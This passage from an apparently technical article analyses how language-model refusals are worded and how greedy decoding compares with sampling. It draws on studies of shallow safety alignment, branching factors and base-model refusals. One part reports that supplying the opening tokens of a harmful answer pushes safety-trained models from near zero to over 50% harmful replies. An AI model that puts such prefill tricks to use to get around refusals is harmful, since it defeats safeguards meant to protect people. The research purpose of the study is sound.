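Sampled replies are more informative. On the 91 requests that Qwen2.5 refused, 57% of samples at a temperature of 2 repeated the first four tokens of the greedy reply, which were nearly always "I'm sorry,". Another 19% opened differently but with a phrase on a list of known refusals, and the remaining 24% matched nothing on the list. The share repeating the greedy opening should be higher at a temperature of 1.

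Refusals look more varied on a wider set of requests. Howard and colleagues sorted 10,190 samples at each temperature, ten for each of the 1,019 harmful requests that Qwen2.5 refused under greedy decoding. Of the refusals sampled at temperature 1, 75.8% began with a listed phrase, compared with 51.1% at temperature 2. The other refusals included statements of purpose ("I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice"), sympathetic openings followed by a refusal, and plain advice against the idea. The list has more than a dozen phrases, so even the most common one may have opened far fewer than 75.8% of the refusals at temperature 1.

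However, greedy decoding compares single tokens, not phrases. "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "I'm here to" and "I understand" probably all begin with the token "I", so their probabilities are added together at the first step. They split only after that, and a compliant continuation could then be more probable than any one of them, as in the version of case 2 with an extra "I" at the front.

### Refusals that explain or redirect

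Some greedy refusals don't open with a refusal. Howard and colleagues examined every greedy refusal that their list of phrases missed and sorted these replies by their first clause. Their categories include deflection, such as offering sympathy, stating the model's purpose or pointing to sources of help. They also include pushback, or claims that the request is illegal, harmful or based on a false premise.

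| Model | Greedy refusals | Not on the list | Deflection | Pushback | Explicit refusal in other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,107 | 225 | 134 | 72 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,275 | 127 | 11 | 49 | 52 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1,313 | 100 | 43 | 13 | 26 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,117 | 30 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,110 | 28 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The list misses about a fifth of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, so the 87 out of 91 comes from an unusually uniform set. The table can't be used to rank the models by variety, because the researchers built part of each list from the model's own refusals, adding 20 phrases for Gemma-4-E2B and only two for Qwen2.5.

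Replies that open with deflection or pushback can end in either refusal or compliance. A reply that begins "I understand you're looking for" may go on to refuse, comply or offer a safer alternative. The first tokens then give little indication of the reply's meaning, and the greedy reply depends on which tokens are chosen later.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply, and that the rest follows from what the model had already learned. They call this shortcut shallow safety alignment, and it would explain why so many refusals begin alike.

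The researchers tested this on base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse. When the researchers wrote the opening of the reply, the models usually continued it with text consistent with that opening.

| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
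| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions of both models gave no harmful replies after any of these openings. Compliant openings determine the meaning less reliably. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%, but many replies were still not harmful. The assumption in the four worked cases that the first token determines the meaning is therefore a better approximation for refusals than for compliance.

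The researchers also compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, along harmful answers written by another model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\text{trained}}(v) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues think this happens because nothing in the training rewards alignment that extends past those first tokens. People who write example replies rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Once a model has learned to refuse from the first word, it almost never produces a harmful opening in training, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

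Later explanations focus on the training calculation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger corrections because they influence every prediction after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that two common training methods mainly change the early tokens. If the first correction barely changes the later tokens, the next correction barely changes them either.

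Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model's probabilities are close to those of the base model, so compliant replies should keep much of the base model's variety. This counts against cases 1 and 2, in which compliance has only two wordings. Because the comparison followed harmful answers, it gives little evidence about how uniform a refusal is after its opening.

Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages that made models suppress harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision, which spreads the effect of the safety training over the assessment, with a peak near the decision. The wording of the assessment can vary before the model decides, and the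 greedy reply follows only one of the possible assessments.

### The branching factor

An opening is a small part of most replies. To describe a whole reply, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. For replies of $N$ tokens it is

$$b = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right), \qquad H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$$

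Here $H$ is the entropy over complete replies, measured with natural logarithms. The value of $b$ is 2 if every step has two equally probable tokens, and 1 if every step has only one possible token. The effective number of different replies is $b^N$, the number of endpoints in a tree that splits into $b$ branches at each of $N$ steps.

Yang and colleagues estimated $b$ from 50 replies per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They calculated the entropy at each step for short replies and used the average log-probability per token for long ones. They mainly compared Llama-2 and Llama-3 base models with the versions trained to follow instructions and chat, which they call aligned models. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories.

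The aligned models typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than the unaligned ones. The gap was largest at the start of a reply, where alignment lowered the factor from 12 to 1.2 in one example. A separate test on stories used a series of models from one training project. Their branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example replies, then to 2.17 after training on preferences between replies.

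The branching factor also tends to fall as a reply gets longer, in both base and aligned models. When the researchers replaced the start of a reply with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. They conclude that much of the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own text, and that alignment training lowers the branching factor overall.

When a model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from, changing the sampling settings should matter less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions. The table shows accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, and at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.

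| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no cutoff | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

Each aligned model lost less accuracy than its base version. But the paper's summary that aligned models typically change by less than 10% is too generous, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost almost 20%, more than the larger base model.

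### Concentration and length

A low branching factor makes the greedy reply, the most probable sequence and the most probable meaning more likely to agree. By the entropy bound used earlier for wordings, the most probable reply has a probability of at least $1/b^N$. If $b^N$ is below 2, that probability is more than half, so greedy decoding produces this reply, and its meaning is also the most probable.

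The effective number of replies, $b^N$, grows quickly with length:

| Branching factor | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 130 | 2.3 million |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 83 million | 5.7 × 10²³ |

At a branching factor of 1.2, the guarantee holds only for replies of up to three tokens. Qi and colleagues' example refusal is 325 tokens long, so it could be worded in an enormous number of ways even if every version began "I cannot fulfill your request".

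Whether refusal or compliance has more wordings may therefore depend more on length than on style. If both have a branching factor of 1.2, but refusals have 30 tokens and compliant replies have 300, then refusal has about 240 effective wordings and compliance has about 5.7 × 10²³. If the wordings within each group were equally probable, the most probable sequence would be a refusal even if the model complied 99% of the time.

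Some evidence suggests that refusals are often shorter than other replies. Howard and colleagues stopped every reply at 128 tokens, and the greedy replies that didn't refuse, most of which answered harmless requests, averaged 122 to 127 tokens, so most of them must have reached the limit. When the researchers used a second, safety-trained model to steer the first two tokens, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 63% of one group of requests that it would otherwise have answered, and these refusals had a median length of only 27 to 33 tokens. The difference would be smaller for a model that lectures the user at length, like Llama-2-7B-Chat in the example above.

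The branching factor alone can't show whether real refusals vary more in wording than compliance. Yang and colleagues didn't measure it on refusals in their main experiments, and it counts two wordings of one meaning as different replies. It is also an average, so it doesn't show where the branches are. If all replies are equally long, cases 1 and 2 have the same branching factor but opposite greedy replies.

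### Refusals by base models

Base models come closer to the conditions of cases 1 and 2. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. Under greedy decoding, the base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. The researchers identified refusals by common opening phrases and expected to miss some, especially from base models, whose wording is less predictable.

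The oldest base model, LLaMA 1 7B, often gave short, blunt refusals, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues altered the base model's internal activity to produce more refusals, it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. The other two base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, often refused much as a chat model would. Their training data may have included text from chat models or been filtered for safety.

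A base model that refuses about half of requests may also be almost evenly divided between refusing and complying on many single requests, though the average alone doesn't show this. When it is, a modest difference in how many wordings or openings refusal and compliance each have can change the greedy reply or the most probable sequence. But a base model's most probable sequence may be neither a refusal nor compliance. In the experiment described earlier, LLaMA-7B's most probable sequence was empty for most of the instructions.

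### A direct measurement

None of these studies compares how widely refusals and compliant replies to the same request vary in wording. Someone with access to a model's probabilities could do so without listing every wording. The entropy of a meaning class, defined earlier, can be rewritten as

$$H_c = \log_2 p(c \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \in c}\bigl[\log_2 p(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where the second term is the average log-probability of the replies in the class, weighted by how often the model produces them. The measurement would have three steps:

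1. Estimate each class's total probability from samples, as described earlier, with no limit on length that would hide a late refusal.
2. Average the log-probabilities of the sampled replies in each class and apply the formula.
3. Search for the most probable reply in each class, starting from its common openings.

Suppose refusals have a total probability of 0.70 and an average log-probability of −30 bits, while compliant replies have 0.30 and −200 bits. Refusals would have an entropy of about 29.5 bits and compliant replies about 198 bits, so compliance would vary far more in wording. The third step is necessary because a class with high entropy can still have one very probable wording.

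Safety-trained models rarely comply with requests they are trained to refuse, so ordinary sampling may yield too few compliant replies. A researcher could supply a compliant opening and sample the rest. The samples would estimate the relative probabilities of replies with that opening, and the model's probability for the opening is their total probability. Repeating this with several openings would cover more of the compliant replies, though never all of them. The first-token probabilities would also show how much refusal and compliance each depend on a single opening, which determines what greedy decoding does.

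### Which of the four cases is most plausible

In case 3, greedy decoding refuses although the model usually complies. This case best fits chat models with stock refusals, including Llama-3.1-8B and, on many requests, Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose, as in the earlier figures for Llama-3.1-8B, that 90% of a model's refusals begin with "I", no compliant reply does, and 31% of compliant replies share their most common first token. Greedy decoding would then refuse whenever the total probability of refusal was above about 26%. Even if all compliant replies shared one first token, this threshold would rise only to about 53%. The greedy reply could therefore wrongly suggest refusal over a wide range of probabilities, but could wrongly suggest compliance only when the probability of refusal was between 50% and 53%. Case 3 is still uncommon, because safety-trained models seldom comply more than half the time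 with requests they refuse under greedy decoding.

Case 1 is partly right for the same models. Their refusals share an opening and may then divide into many wordings, but long compliant replies divide into even more. The case becomes plausible when the harmful request has a short or fixed answer, such as a single name or a memorised passage. Most of the probability of complying can then fall on one string, which may be more probable than any single refusal.

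Cases 2 and 4 arise only if refusals are split between several openings. These cases are less plausible for models with stock refusals and more plausible for base models, models that assess a request before deciding, and requests that a chat model tends to deflect or push back on. In chat models, the split is more likely to come after a shared first token such as "I" than at the first token.
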